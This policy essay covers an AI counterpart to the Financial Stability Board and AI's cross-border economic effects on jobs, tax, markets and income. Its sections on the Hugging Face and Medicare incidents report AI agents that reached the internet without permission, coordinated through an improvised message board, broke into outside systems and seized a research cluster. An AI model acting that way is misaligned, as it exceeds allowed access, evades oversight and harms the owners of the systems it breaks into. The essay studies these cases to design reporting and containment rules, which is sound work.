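The best-known product of this system is a list, dating from November 2011, of banks whose failure could damage the whole world economy. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for banks, scores them on thirteen indicators, according to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025). The indicators measure things such as a bank's size, its links to other banks and the complexity of its business. Banks with higher scores must hold more capital above the ordinary minimum to absorb losses.

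Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026) gives the 25 November 2026 list of the world's most important banks. JPMorgan Chase must hold extra capital worth 2.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. Five banks must hold 2 per cent, seven 1.5 per cent and sixteen 1 per cent. The top category, at 3.5 per cent, is deliberately empty, to discourage banks from growing into it. BNP Paribas moved up this year from 1.5 to 2 per cent. For a bank with €800 billion in risk-weighted assets, that increase requires another €4 billion in capital by January 2028.

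National authorities impose obligations on the listed banks. In the United States, the Federal Reserve sets the capital buffers itself (Gandel, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*, 2026). Listed banks must also plan for their own failure and issue debt that can absorb losses (Mondo Visione, *FSB Publishes 2025 G-SIB List*, 2025). Senior regulators from the main countries involved review each bank's plan in a crisis management group.

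### What the bank failures of 2023 revealed

Large banks hold considerably more capital than they did in 2008. It is hard to say how much credit the FSB deserves, because the Basel Committee wrote the capital rules and national regulators enforced them. The FSB's main contribution was probably to keep dozens of authorities working towards the same standards and to make it obvious which of them were late in adopting them.

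In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in a day, and regulators closed it the next morning. The bank was not on the Financial Stability Board's list of global systemically important banks, but the American authorities decided that its failure threatened the financial system and protected every depositor.

Credit Suisse was on the Financial Stability Board's list of systemically important banks, which ranks banks by how much damage their failure would do, not by how likely they are to fail. GlobalCapital's *European banks move down G-SIB ranks* reported that an earlier edition of the list had lowered the bank's capital requirement. Credit Suisse met its capital requirements and had a plan for its own failure, but its customers left anyway. The Swiss authorities put the plan aside and arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, with central bank loans and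 a government guarantee. Years of joint planning may still have helped officials in several countries complete the rescue in a weekend.

Most countries have no seat on the FSB. It reaches about 70 other jurisdictions through six regional groups, but these jurisdictions take no part in its decisions. New Rules for Global Finance's *Global Financial Governance & Impact Report 2013* (2013) proposed that the FSB respond formally to the groups' recommendations, give their non-member co-chairs full seats, and aim for nearly universal membership in the long term. The existing membership covers the financial centres where a crisis is most likely to start but leaves out most of the countries that would suffer from one.

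### The same functions applied to AI

The FSB has already reached the limits of its mandate on AI. In August 2026 its chair, Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, asked G20 governments to support the safe release of frontier models (FSB, 2026). He warned that many jurisdictions had no effective procedures for managing their development and release (PYMNTS's *FSB Warns Frontier AI Could Threaten Global Financial Stability*). But the FSB is a board of financial officials and can do little to help hospitals or government websites.

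A Geotechnology Stability Board would start by drawing up a list of systemically important AI developers from a small number of candidates. Scoring them by users or revenue would overlook models that a company runs only internally. The model chiefly responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face, for example, was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Better indicators would be how much compute a developer controls, how many essential services depend on it, and what its strongest internal model can do.

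Deciding what listing should entail is harder. Regulators can ask a bank for another half a percentage point of capital, but containing AI agents has no comparable unit. The board could instead attach specific duties to each category, such as outside testing before internal use, or staff on call at all hours who can stop every running agent. It could also copy the empty top category by setting the strictest duties in advance for a capability that no developer has reached.

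Technical bodies would draft common safeguards and national governments would make them law, as they do with banking standards. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* summarises 12 practices the FSB has proposed for financial firms that use AI. These could be a starting point, though they cover using AI rather than building it. Peer reviewers could then check whether each country can receive a warning and act on it, perhaps by sending an unannounced test warning.

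Each listed developer could have a crisis group made up of its home regulator and the regulators of the countries that depend on it most. The group would agree in advance who can order the agents to stop, which accounts to cut off and which records to keep. None of this requires a treaty, and most of it is inexpensive.

### Removing a dangerous open model

Bremmer and Suleyman accepted that the board's power to take down open models would mean "some level of online censorship".

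The board would presumably ask the website hosting the model to delete it, and ask national authorities to order other hosts and cloud companies to do the same. If 10,000 people had already downloaded the model, even getting 99.9 per cent of those copies deleted would leave ten, and anyone who had one could upload it again.

Removal could still keep a model from casual users. It would work best on very large models, which need more hardware than most people own, because cloud companies could refuse to run them. It would do little against a government or a well-funded criminal group, and its effect would shrink as cheaper machines became able to run similar models.

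American officials had a comparable problem with encryption in the 1990s. Phil Zimmermann released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad despite American export controls. The government investigated him for about three years before dropping the case, and by 2000 it had lifted most of the controls. That year an American appeals court held that the constitution's protection of free speech covers source code. It is unclear whether this would extend to a model's weights, but an order to delete them would probably be challenged in court.

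Governments could also use a removal power to suppress models for political reasons. The term "extremely dangerous" could cover a model that helps amateurs make a pathogen, but a government might also apply it to one that answers questions about a massacre. The board would need a narrow definition based on tested capabilities, and it would have to publish its reasons and allow appeals. Removing models could also deprive defenders of tools they use. OpenAI (2026) reports that Hugging Face was already using open-source models to reconstruct the attack when OpenAI contacted it in July.

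The FSB decides by consensus, which is badly suited to this task because two dozen governments are unlikely to agree in the hours before a model spreads. A small panel could recommend removal, and its recommendation would lapse after a few days unless the members confirmed it. Testing open models before release, while the developer holds the only copy, would be better still.

### Who knew about the attack on Hugging Face

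Hugging Face runs a widely used website for sharing AI models and data. The agents that attacked it were looking for answers to a test of hacking skills that OpenAI had given them. They were running with weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public models have.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They fixed the flaws they had found, and the tests resumed. On 11 July agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

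Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and admitted responsibility on 21 July. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. In its first statement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not mention that this was three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

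A duty to report containment failures would have applied in May, even though a duty limited to harm to outsiders would not. A regulator who received such a report might have asked why tests were continuing. But the managers could not have reported what their staff had not told them, so the rule would have to cover how a company records and escalates such observations, as well as what it sends to the board.

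The board could have made a clearer difference on 16 July by sending Hugging Face's report to every listed developer and requiring each to check its own agents within 24 hours. After the news was published, OpenAI took four days to connect the attack to its own agents. Under such a requirement, it might have stopped the tests by 17 July, two days before its agents took control of one of its research clusters. Hugging Face would have gained less, because it had already contained the attack.

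An independent board could also have set the terms of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI commissioned the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the observations in May and the week in which OpenAI learned what its agents had done. The public knows about the earlier warnings mainly because OpenAI described them in its technical report, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing them, but an investigation should not depend on the company's willingness to do so.

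### The Medicare files and the unread email

The Australian case caused less damage, but the communication was worse. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved non-public files, though OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had opened patients' records.

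Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the next three months from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, while reviewing old agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address for public reports of security flaws. Agency staff saw the message about 36 hours later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator.

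| Period in 2026 | Length | Cause of the delay | What would have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia had noticed | Monitoring of agents and of the portal |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | A reporting deadline |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 days | The warning moved slowly through the government | A contact point with staff on duty |

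A 48-hour deadline would have saved about 27 of these 92 days, and a proper contact point would have saved most of the last nine. The longest delay would have remained, because nobody can report a breach they have not noticed. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a hearing on 6 October that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). The government is investigating why its systems missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

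OpenAI attributed its silence after 12 August to "validating and investigating the facts", as ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported. Companies have reason to check before raising an alarm, but the organisation that owns the affected system can help them check. Kwon conceded that it was better to share partial information. He said OpenAI now watched its training runs in real time and had warned the state of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. That improvement came from both better monitoring and faster reporting.

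Voluntary disclosure did not fill the gap. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, with six examples. It left out the Medicare breach because cases that affect outsiders go on what the company calls its "Slow Track" (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*). A board could set separate deadlines for notifying the owner of a flawed system and for notifying the public, since only the public notice needs to wait until the owner can repair the flaw.

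National laws would be of limited help. California has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office since January 2026, normally within 15 days, but its definition concentrates on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. An incident involving a few files of health statistics in Canberra would probably fall outside it. Australia is considering its own reporting rule, which OpenAI told the October hearing it would welcome. By the time of the hearing, the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. An international board could set a common deadline and reporting form, and pass warnings to countries that have no AI law. If it admitted only the largest economies, as the FSB does, it would need another way to reach other countries.

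### Powers that AI regulators lack

The FSB can function with little power of its own because its members have strong powers. A central bank can lend to a bank that has run short of cash. Regulators can stop a bank's dividends, replace its managers or close it over a weekend, using powers that many of them had long before the FSB existed. Few AI regulators have comparable powers. It is unclear, for example, who outside OpenAI could have ordered it to halt its tests in July.

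Money may also be less useful in an AI crisis than in a financial one. A bank run is partly a loss of confidence, so a credible promise from a central bank can end it. Such a promise would not stop an AI agent that is already inside a network, or recover a model that thousands of people have copied. Responders would need engineers, access to the affected machines and legal authority to switch systems off, possibly in several countries at once.

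Defenders of the proposal can reply that the FSB also began with little more than information sharing and peer pressure. Its predecessor, the Forum of 1999, was a place for officials to exchange information. The FSB published the first list of banks in 2011 and became a legal entity, an association under Swiss law, only in 2013, a step that FSB (2018) describes as part of a "gradual approach". An AI board could likewise begin by exchanging incident reports and add duties as its members came to trust it.

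The history supports starting without a treaty, but it also suggests that the rest could take a long time. The first list came twelve years after the Forum was created. A decade of sharing information did not prevent the crash of 2008, and governments strengthened the body only afterwards. From the beginning, the Forum's members also had the power to act on what they learned, whereas most AI regulators would have to acquire their powers while the board was being built.

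Australia may be among the first countries to set mandatory reporting rules. Its government plans AI safety legislation for 2027, and Kwon has said that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting there and elsewhere (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). If several governments passed compatible rules, a board would have deadlines to coordinate and authorities able to enforce them. Until then, it could at least keep a list of officials who answer urgent messages. With such a list, OpenAI's September warning would have reached the right people about a week sooner.

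## Which of AI's economic effects cross borders

A stability board for emergencies would do little about lost jobs or shrinking tax revenue, and Bremmer and Suleyman designed no other regime for these problems. The world may not need one, since governments already have their own labour laws, taxes and welfare systems.

One way to define a cross-border effect is as harm that decisions made in one country cause in another, whose government cannot prevent or repair it at a reasonable cost with its own laws and money. A problem does not qualify just because many countries have it. Populations are ageing in dozens of countries, for example, but each can reform its own pensions without asking the others.

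### Jobs, and what "exposed" means

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimates that AI could affect about 40 per cent of jobs worldwide. Its managing director puts the share of "exposed" jobs in advanced economies at about 60 per cent (Georgieva 2026, *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*). The IMF's figure for low-income countries is 23 per cent, according to People Matters, a publication on employment.

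These figures measure how exposed jobs are to AI and do not forecast unemployment. They originate in a 2024 IMF staff paper by Mauro Cazzaniga and colleagues, which compared the abilities each occupation requires with those AI has. An occupation counted as highly exposed if the overlap was greater than in the typical occupation. The paper then assessed whether AI would more probably help the worker or replace them. Judges and surgeons are highly exposed, but few societies would let software pass sentence or perform surgery unsupervised, so AI should mostly make them more productive. Telemarketers are also highly exposed but lack this protection, so AI is more likely to replace them. In advanced economies, roughly 27 per cent of all jobs were in highly exposed occupations where AI would more probably help workers, and 33 per cent were in those where it would more probably replace them. The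 second figure counts jobs for which demand might fall, not jobs that the IMF expects to disappear. In The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), Georgieva described the 40 per cent as "jobs either augmented or downgraded or eliminated".

The clearest sign of actual harm is among young workers. In August 2026 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Their paper's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", which is compatible with this gap. If these young workers would normally make up 2 per cent of the labour force, a 19 per cent gap would amount to 0.38 per cent of it. If half of those affected found other work, unemployment would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points, which ordinary fluctuations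 could easily hide.

The same distinction helps reconcile two statements Georgieva made in October 2026. On the 12th she said that AI was already hollowing out demand for many workers who do routine tasks, according to The Straits Times' *IMF chief alarmed at ‘slow-moving tsunami’ of AI for jobs*. Three days later she wrote that there was "no apparent impact on the job market" so far. Her article cites IMF research on Asia and the Pacific, where employers' demand had fallen by about 10 per cent in occupations highly exposed to AI but had grown for workers who can use it. Demand can therefore move between occupations without much change in the total.

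AI may not be the only cause of the gap for young workers, or even the main one. American job advertisements for software developers began to fall in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Interest rates were rising, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. An earlier version of the Stanford study, from 2025, compared workers within the same company, which removes the effect of any shock that hits all of a company's staff equally. But companies short of money may stop hiring beginners first, and the comparison does not fully rule out that explanation. If the gap kept growing after hiring recovered elsewhere, that would be stronger evidence of AI's role than any single year's figure.

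The evidence suggests that a fairly small group is probably being harmed now, though the cause is disputed. Mass unemployment remains a conjecture. An IMF study projects a positive net effect on jobs, although many of the new jobs are in services that "don't pay a lot", as Georgieva put it in Broadband Breakfast's *IMF-World Bank Meetings Focus on Global Risks and Potential Benefits of AI* (2026).

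Most of this disruption is a domestic problem. If a German insurer stops hiring junior clerks, the German government can pay for retraining or extend unemployment benefits without permission from abroad. At the same meetings, Tiff Macklem of the Bank of Canada compared AI with trade, which brought an overall benefit even though many people lost their livelihoods. He said countries have to help those who lose out, or "you get a backlash".

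The comparison also shows how one country's failure to help displaced workers can harm other countries. Part of the backlash against trade took the form of tariffs, which hurt exporters in countries that had no say in how the United States treated its former factory workers. Governments could similarly respond to a backlash against AI by restricting imported digital services. That is speculative, and the best protection would still be a decent domestic safety net.

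### Two ways to lose tax revenue

Governments get most of their tax income from labour, so they could lose revenue if AI moves income from wages to profits. They could lose more if companies then record those profits in another country. Only the second loss clearly needs international cooperation.

A hypothetical company pays $100 million in wages, on which the government collects 30 per cent in income tax and social contributions. The company replaces the workers with an AI service costing $40 million and keeps the other $60 million as extra profit. The tax on profits is 20 per cent. For simplicity, all of the AI supplier's revenue counts as profit.

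| | Tax on wages | Tax on the company's extra profit | Tax on the supplier's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $30m | – | – | $30m |
| AI supplier in the same country | – | $12m | $8m | $20m |
| AI supplier abroad | – | $12m | – | $12m |
| AI supplier abroad, and the company moves its extra profit to a tax haven | – | – | – | $0 |

The first $10 million of the loss arises because the government taxes profits less heavily than wages, and it could change those rates by itself. The remaining $20 million depends on where companies report their profits. The example overstates the loss, since displaced workers usually find other jobs and pay tax again. If half of them found work at the same wage, the government would recover $15 million. Shareholders may also pay tax on their dividends, and an AI supplier has large costs, which reduce its taxable profit.

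International tax rules are about a century old and depend on physical presence, as the OECD explains. A country may therefore be unable to tax the substantial profits a company earns from customers there if the company has no office in the country. AI models are well suited to this arrangement because their owner can run them from a distant data centre and assign the rights to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, which then charges the rest of the group for using those rights.

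Companies were shifting profits between countries long before they sold AI models. In 2019 the IMF estimated that countries outside the OECD were losing about $200 billion a year to profit shifting, or 1.3 per cent of their GDP, according to Tax Research UK's *The IMF says its time for tax reform* (2019). Poorer countries tend to rely more on corporate tax, so the loss affects them more.

But the problem has probably become less severe since then. The IMF's October 2026 study of corporate taxation found that reported profits now respond less to differences in tax rates, and that rules against tax avoidance are tying profits more closely to real investment. The American tax lawyers Armitage and Perez (2026) describe a similar change in *Financier Worldwide Indepth Features Global Tax 2026*. Before 2018, an American company paid 35 per cent on profits from its operations at home and could pay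 nothing on profits it moved abroad. It now pays 21 per cent at home and generally at least 14 per cent on profits it moves abroad, so moving a dollar of profit generally saves at most 7 cents in tax, down from as much as 35. This mainly protects American revenue, and gives Kenya no right to tax what an American AI company earns from Kenyan subscribers.

A government that tries to replace lost wage taxes by taxing profits more heavily can also lose foreign investment. The IMF found that when a country raises its corporate tax rate by one percentage point relative to others, inflows of foreign direct investment fall by a total of about 0.5 per cent of GDP over three years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *IMF warns debt-financed tax cuts increase global interest rates*. For a country that normally attracts 2 per cent of GDP a year, that is a twelfth of three years' inflows. Governments also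 appear to imitate each other's tax cuts. A one-point cut abroad goes together with a cut of about 0.4 points at home, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Analiză FMI*, a Romanian summary of the study. These are averages across many countries and do not prove that each cut caused the next, but they fit the complaint that one country's tax policy limits another's.

Profit shifting already causes harm across borders, and AI could make it worse. The loss of wage taxes to AI is a credible risk, but nobody has yet measured it. Georgieva says only that AI "could" erode the tax base. Governments could also turn to other taxes they control, including those on consumption, land and their own residents' capital income. These would raise less in a country whose residents own few shares in the companies that profit from AI.

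### How a fall in AI shares would spread

Stock markets can fall without doing much damage elsewhere if investors bought their shares with their own money, because they bear the loss and nobody defaults. In October 2025 the IMF was relatively calm about the AI boom for this reason. Its chief economist at the time, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, said companies had financed the boom mainly with equity, so a correction need not spread to the financial system.

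Since then, the companies have borrowed much more. The hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies that build most AI data centres, now issue 10 per cent of the world's new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe. Their share was less than 1 per cent in 2024, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*.

Many of the companies also depend on one another. In a typical circular deal, a cloud company invests in an AI developer, which promises to spend money on the cloud company's data centres. In 14 such deals since 2023, investors put in about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt and were promised $1.4 trillion in future revenue, according to IMF figures in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026).

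Developers can keep these promises only if they sell enough. If a developer earns much less than it expected, the shares that the cloud company holds in it lose value, and the developer can no longer pay for all the computing it agreed to buy. The cloud company's own shares and bonds then fall, and it orders less from chipmakers.

Investors who have borrowed to buy AI shares would make the fall steeper. A fund might invest $100 million of its own money and $200 million in loans in AI shares. If the shares fall by 10 per cent, the fund holds $270 million in shares and still owes $200 million, leaving $70 million of its own. To return to three dollars of shares for each dollar of its own, it has to sell $60 million of shares, more than a fifth of its holdings, in a falling market. Something like this happened in July 2026 to the hedge fund Situational Awareness, which had to sell after losses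 on concentrated AI positions. Realtid's *IMF*, a Swedish article on the International Monetary Fund's findings, reports that hedge funds' gross share positions and borrowing against shares have grown since 2024 from 10 to about 15 per cent of advanced economies' GDP.

The losses would cross borders because investors around the world own these shares and bonds. A pension fund in another country could lose money on an American data centre that its own government cannot regulate. Emerging markets might suffer even if their savers owned no AI shares. The IMF noted in April 2026 that investment funds and other nonbanks increasingly dominate the flow of money into these countries, and that some of these investors pull out when global conditions worsen. Local borrowing then becomes more expensive.

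AI's economic effects also cross borders through trade. World trade in AI goods grew by 29 per cent between 2023 and 2025, compared with 8.3 per cent for trade as a whole, according to *IMF flags risks from AI slump, West Asia war and rising debt* (2026). Exporters of chips and servers would lose orders if data-centre construction slowed.

In an IMF scenario cited in the same report, a sharp fall in AI investment and share prices leaves world GDP 1.1 per cent lower by 2028 and American output 1.8 per cent lower. The United States produces between about 15 and 26 per cent of world output, depending on whether the figures are adjusted for price differences between countries, so on either measure the rest of the world would lose nearly 1 per cent on average. That would be painful for countries that had no part in the decisions, but IMF officials do not think it would cause a global recession.

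This could happen even if AI delivers its promised productivity gains. The IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* points out that stronger competition could still lower the profits investors expect. Users would then benefit from cheap models at the expense of those who own costly data centres.

This is a credible risk, but it has not yet happened. On 13 October 2026, the day the IMF published its warning, a sell-off of AI shares across Asia lowered South Korea's main index by 5.5 per cent. The sell-off shows how quickly a change in investor sentiment can spread to several countries, though one day of losses is not a crisis. The IMF's figures do not include an estimate of how likely the severe scenario is.

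Of the four effects, this one fits the test best. National regulators can do a good deal, such as limiting how much their banks lend to AI companies or to the funds that invest in them. But other countries cannot stop American companies from borrowing too much, and a regulator can hardly judge its own banks' risk without knowing what those companies owe to lenders elsewhere. The FSB already coordinates regulators on financial risks, so cooperation here would not require a new body.

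### Who earns the income

A few countries collect most of the income from AI. American companies design the leading chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of the processors and memory. American and Chinese companies own nearly all the leading models. When an American cloud company builds a data centre, much of the money goes to Asian suppliers. These imports offset part of the boost that AI investment gives to American growth, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth*. The IMF has raised its forecasts for South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand, which all supply hardware.

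In October 2026 the IMF calculated that 32 countries accounted for 95 per cent of world growth, down from 54 in April. AI is only part of the reason, because the war in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices and sent several Gulf economies into deep recession. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reports that the worst-placed countries, many of them poor, import energy and have little connection to the AI industry. Expensive oil makes them poorer. They have gained little from the AI boom, so they fall further behind the countries that have, but the boom has not necessarily made them worse off.

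Some countries could lose income they already have. According to the industry's association, the Philippines earned about $38 billion in 2024 from call centres, back-office work and related services, roughly 8 per cent of GDP. The industry employed about 1.8 million people, many of them doing the routine office work that AI handles best. If foreign clients cut their spending by a fifth, the country would lose $7.6 billion a year, or about 1.6 per cent of GDP. The clients would keep part of that money and pay the rest to AI companies. Both would probably be in the United States, where the Philippine government cannot tax them to retrain its workers.

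So far this is conjecture. The Philippine industry was still growing in 2024, two years after chatbots became widely available. The 10 per cent fall in demand for exposed occupations in Asia and the Pacific is a warning sign, but it does not show that exports have fallen. Filipino workers might also use AI to take on more complicated work at wages still far below American ones.

Whether such a loss would justify international action is a matter of fairness as much as economics. Economists distinguish harm that bypasses the market, such as pollution, from harm that works through prices, such as losing customers to a cheaper competitor. Pollution usually makes the world as a whole poorer than it needs to be, while a cheaper competitor usually makes it richer, so the winners could in principle compensate the losers. Within a country, taxes and benefits automatically provide some of this compensation,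 but no comparable system transfers money from an insurance company in Ohio to a call centre in Manila.

The gap can be seen as mainly domestic, because reliable electricity, schools and a sound legal system are largely national responsibilities. Georgieva says rich countries are three times better equipped in digital infrastructure than low-income ones, and a chip export agreement alone would not change that. She also warns against treating the low exposure of poor countries' jobs as protection, because it partly reflects how little AI they use. This argument is convincing about what poor countries need to do, but less so about who can pay for it. A government that already spends much of its revenue on interest may know which power lines it needs but be unable to afford them.

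## International tools for managing economic disruption

A government that loses wage tax revenue or export income to AI can already turn to several international organisations. Some monitor the world's economies, and others write labour standards, coordinate taxes or lend money. Most are decades old, so each would need to adapt its data, rules or funds to deal with AI.

| Task | Body | Legal basis | Ordinary use | What it would need for AI |
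|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | International Monetary Fund (IMF) | Article IV of its founding agreement | Regular reviews of each member's economy | Figures on AI companies' debts and on trade in AI services |
| Monitor | OECD | 1960 convention, under which its 38 members supply information | Comparable statistics | Usage data from AI companies, and from countries outside its membership |
| Set standards | International Labour Organization (ILO) | 1919 constitution; its conventions bind states that ratify them | Minimum rules for labour law | Rules on automated decisions in ordinary jobs |
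| Coordinate taxes | OECD/G20 Inclusive Framework | Political agreement that countries turn into national law | Minimum tax on large companies | A share of the revenue for customers' countries |
| Lend | IMF | Article V of its founding agreement | Loans to countries short of foreign currency | Longer loans for lasting losses of exports |
| Lend | World Bank | Its founding agreement | Finance for projects and reforms | Money that arrives soon after a shock |
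| Share gains | None | None | Voluntary aid | Payers with a reason to pay |

### Monitoring jobs and investment

IMF economists visit most member countries every year, discuss policy with officials and report to the IMF's executive board. Members must supply economic data but need not follow the advice. The IMF therefore has the most influence over governments that may want a loan, and much less over the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are.

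Besides warning about AI companies' debts, the IMF has begun to give governments policy advice on AI. In October 2026, Georgieva recommended that they revise their medium-term budget plans, keep unemployment insurance, expand retraining, and avoid taxes that favour or impede automation too much. The next day she told a panel at the IMF's annual meetings in Bangkok that without safeguards the risks might exceed the opportunities. According to Financial Express, the panel set no detailed global rules. At the same meetings, American officials were trying to get the term "super intelligence" into the statement of the IMF's steering committee, while Germany's finance minister said he would keep calling it artificial intelligence.

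The OECD and the ILO have concentrated on measurement. In June 2025 the OECD published indicators that rate AI on a five-level scale for nine human abilities, such as language and problem solving. The ILO estimated the same year that one worker in four is in an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, but that only 3.3 per cent of jobs are in the most exposed group. The IMF puts the exposed share at 40 per cent because it defines exposure differently. A labour minister can't use either organisation's estimates to work out how many people to retrain.

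Better indicators have been proposed. Social Europe's *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs* describes a Brussels workshop that chose four priorities: vacancies for junior staff, AI exposure and adoption by occupation, AI-driven changes in how companies are organised, and labour's share of national income. These would help governments distinguish between problems. If junior vacancies fell while labour's share stayed the same, young workers would need help, but the tax base would probably be safe. If labour's share also fell, the tax base would be at risk too.

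AI companies hold the most reliable data on who uses their systems and for what, and the workshop's organisers want to require them to give researchers access. International bodies filled a similar gap after the 2008 financial crisis. The G20 asked the IMF and the FSB to identify the data regulators had lacked, and national statistical offices then started collecting much of it. The same method could work for AI without a treaty, although national laws would have to require the companies to share their data.

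### What the ILO's new convention covers

On 12 June 2026 the ILO adopted the first binding international rules on management by algorithm. Its *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) applies to companies that use automated systems to organise paid work, such as ride-hailing and delivery apps. Before hiring workers, these companies must tell them how automated systems monitor them or make decisions about their work. Workers can ask for a written explanation of significant decisions that harm them. If a system withholds their pay or closes their account, they can also request a review with appropriate human involvement.

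Governments, employers and unions all vote on ILO conventions. The vote on the platform work convention was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to National Law Review's *ILO Adopts First Global Labor Standard for Platform Work* (2026). The American and New Zealand governments voted against it, and Britain and India abstained. The American delegate urged "extreme caution" about binding rules in fast-changing parts of the economy, according to The Straits Times' *World's first gig economy treaty adopted at UN labour organisation*.

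The convention takes effect a year after two countries have ratified it, and it binds only countries that ratify it. A country can withdraw only during one year in every ten. Members must report on how they apply it, and ILO experts publicly criticise those that fall short. The organisation can also ask its members to take measures against a persistent offender, but it has done so only against Myanmar and Belarus.

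Protections for platform workers could naturally be extended to ordinary employees, since algorithms may also manage warehouse workers and bank clerks. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* argues that the urgency of protecting platform workers does not show that only they face these risks. But even a broader convention would not protect people whom AI replaces. The ILO's 1982 convention on dismissal comes closer, because it requires employers to consult workers' representatives before dismissing people for technological reasons. However, only about 35 countries apply it, and it does not help graduates who are never hired.

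### The global minimum tax in numbers

The global minimum tax aims to make corporate groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in every country where they operate. More than 135 countries and territories agreed on the plan in 2021, and each participant has to write the rules into its own law. More than 60 had done so by August 2026, according to GGI Global Alliance's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026).

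Suppose a group earns $10 billion in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent. It pays $500 million there. The minimum tax on those earnings, at 15 per cent, is $1.5 billion, so the group owes a top-up of $1 billion before allowances.

The allowances exempt part of the profit from the top-up if the group has staff and physical assets in the country. Companies that shift profits there only on paper therefore pay more top-up on the same profit than companies that build something there. In 2026 the exempt amount equals 9.4 per cent of payroll and 7.4 per cent of tangible assets, and both rates will fall to 5 per cent by 2033. If the $10 billion comes from licensing an AI model that belongs to a subsidiary with a small office, the allowances make almost no difference. If the subsidiary also has a $20 billion data centre, about $1.5 billion of its profit is exempt and the top-up falls to about $850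 million.

Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026) explains which countries can collect the top-up tax. The low-tax country has the first claim if it charges its own top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can collect the tax, with other countries where the group operates as a backstop.

Groups with American parent companies now follow different rules. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in January 2025 and threatened to retaliate against countries that applied it to American companies. In January 2026 the Inclusive Framework, which has 147 members, exempted these groups from the second and third kinds of collection, on the grounds that the United States already has comparable taxes. They still owe any top-up tax that a low-tax country itself charges.

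| | Group with a German parent | Group with an American parent, from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Low-tax country charges a top-up | Low-tax country collects $1 billion | Low-tax country collects $1 billion |
| Low-tax country charges none | Germany collects $1 billion | Nobody collects a top-up; the United States applies its own tax on foreign profits |

That American tax brings the total rate on foreign profits to about 14 per cent, close to 15, but it generally pools a group's foreign profits, whereas the global rules apply to each country separately. If the group also earned $10 billion in a country with a 30 per cent tax rate, it would pay $3.5 billion abroad on $20 billion of profit, an average of 17.5 per cent. It would then probably owe the United States nothing more on those profits, and the first $10 billion would still be taxed at only 5 per cent.

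The exemption matters for AI because most of the companies likely to make very large profits from AI have American parent companies. It also changes the incentives of low-tax countries. Under the original rules, a country that declined to charge a top-up tax left the money for another government to collect. Now it can save an American group money by not charging one. The new package limits this slightly, because a country loses official recognition for its top-up tax if it exempts American groups, but a country may still choose to have no top-up tax.

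The OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025) says the deal preserves the gains made so far and protects developing countries' right to tax income earned in their territory first. Zorka Milin, a corporate transparency campaigner, says in the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* that the deal "simultaneously waters down and preserves" the tax. That seems accurate, since the deal kept the system going but removed much of its pressure on the largest AI companies. The OECD has promised to study the effects, and in September 2026 it published a method for countries to review each other's laws, described in Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework* (2026).

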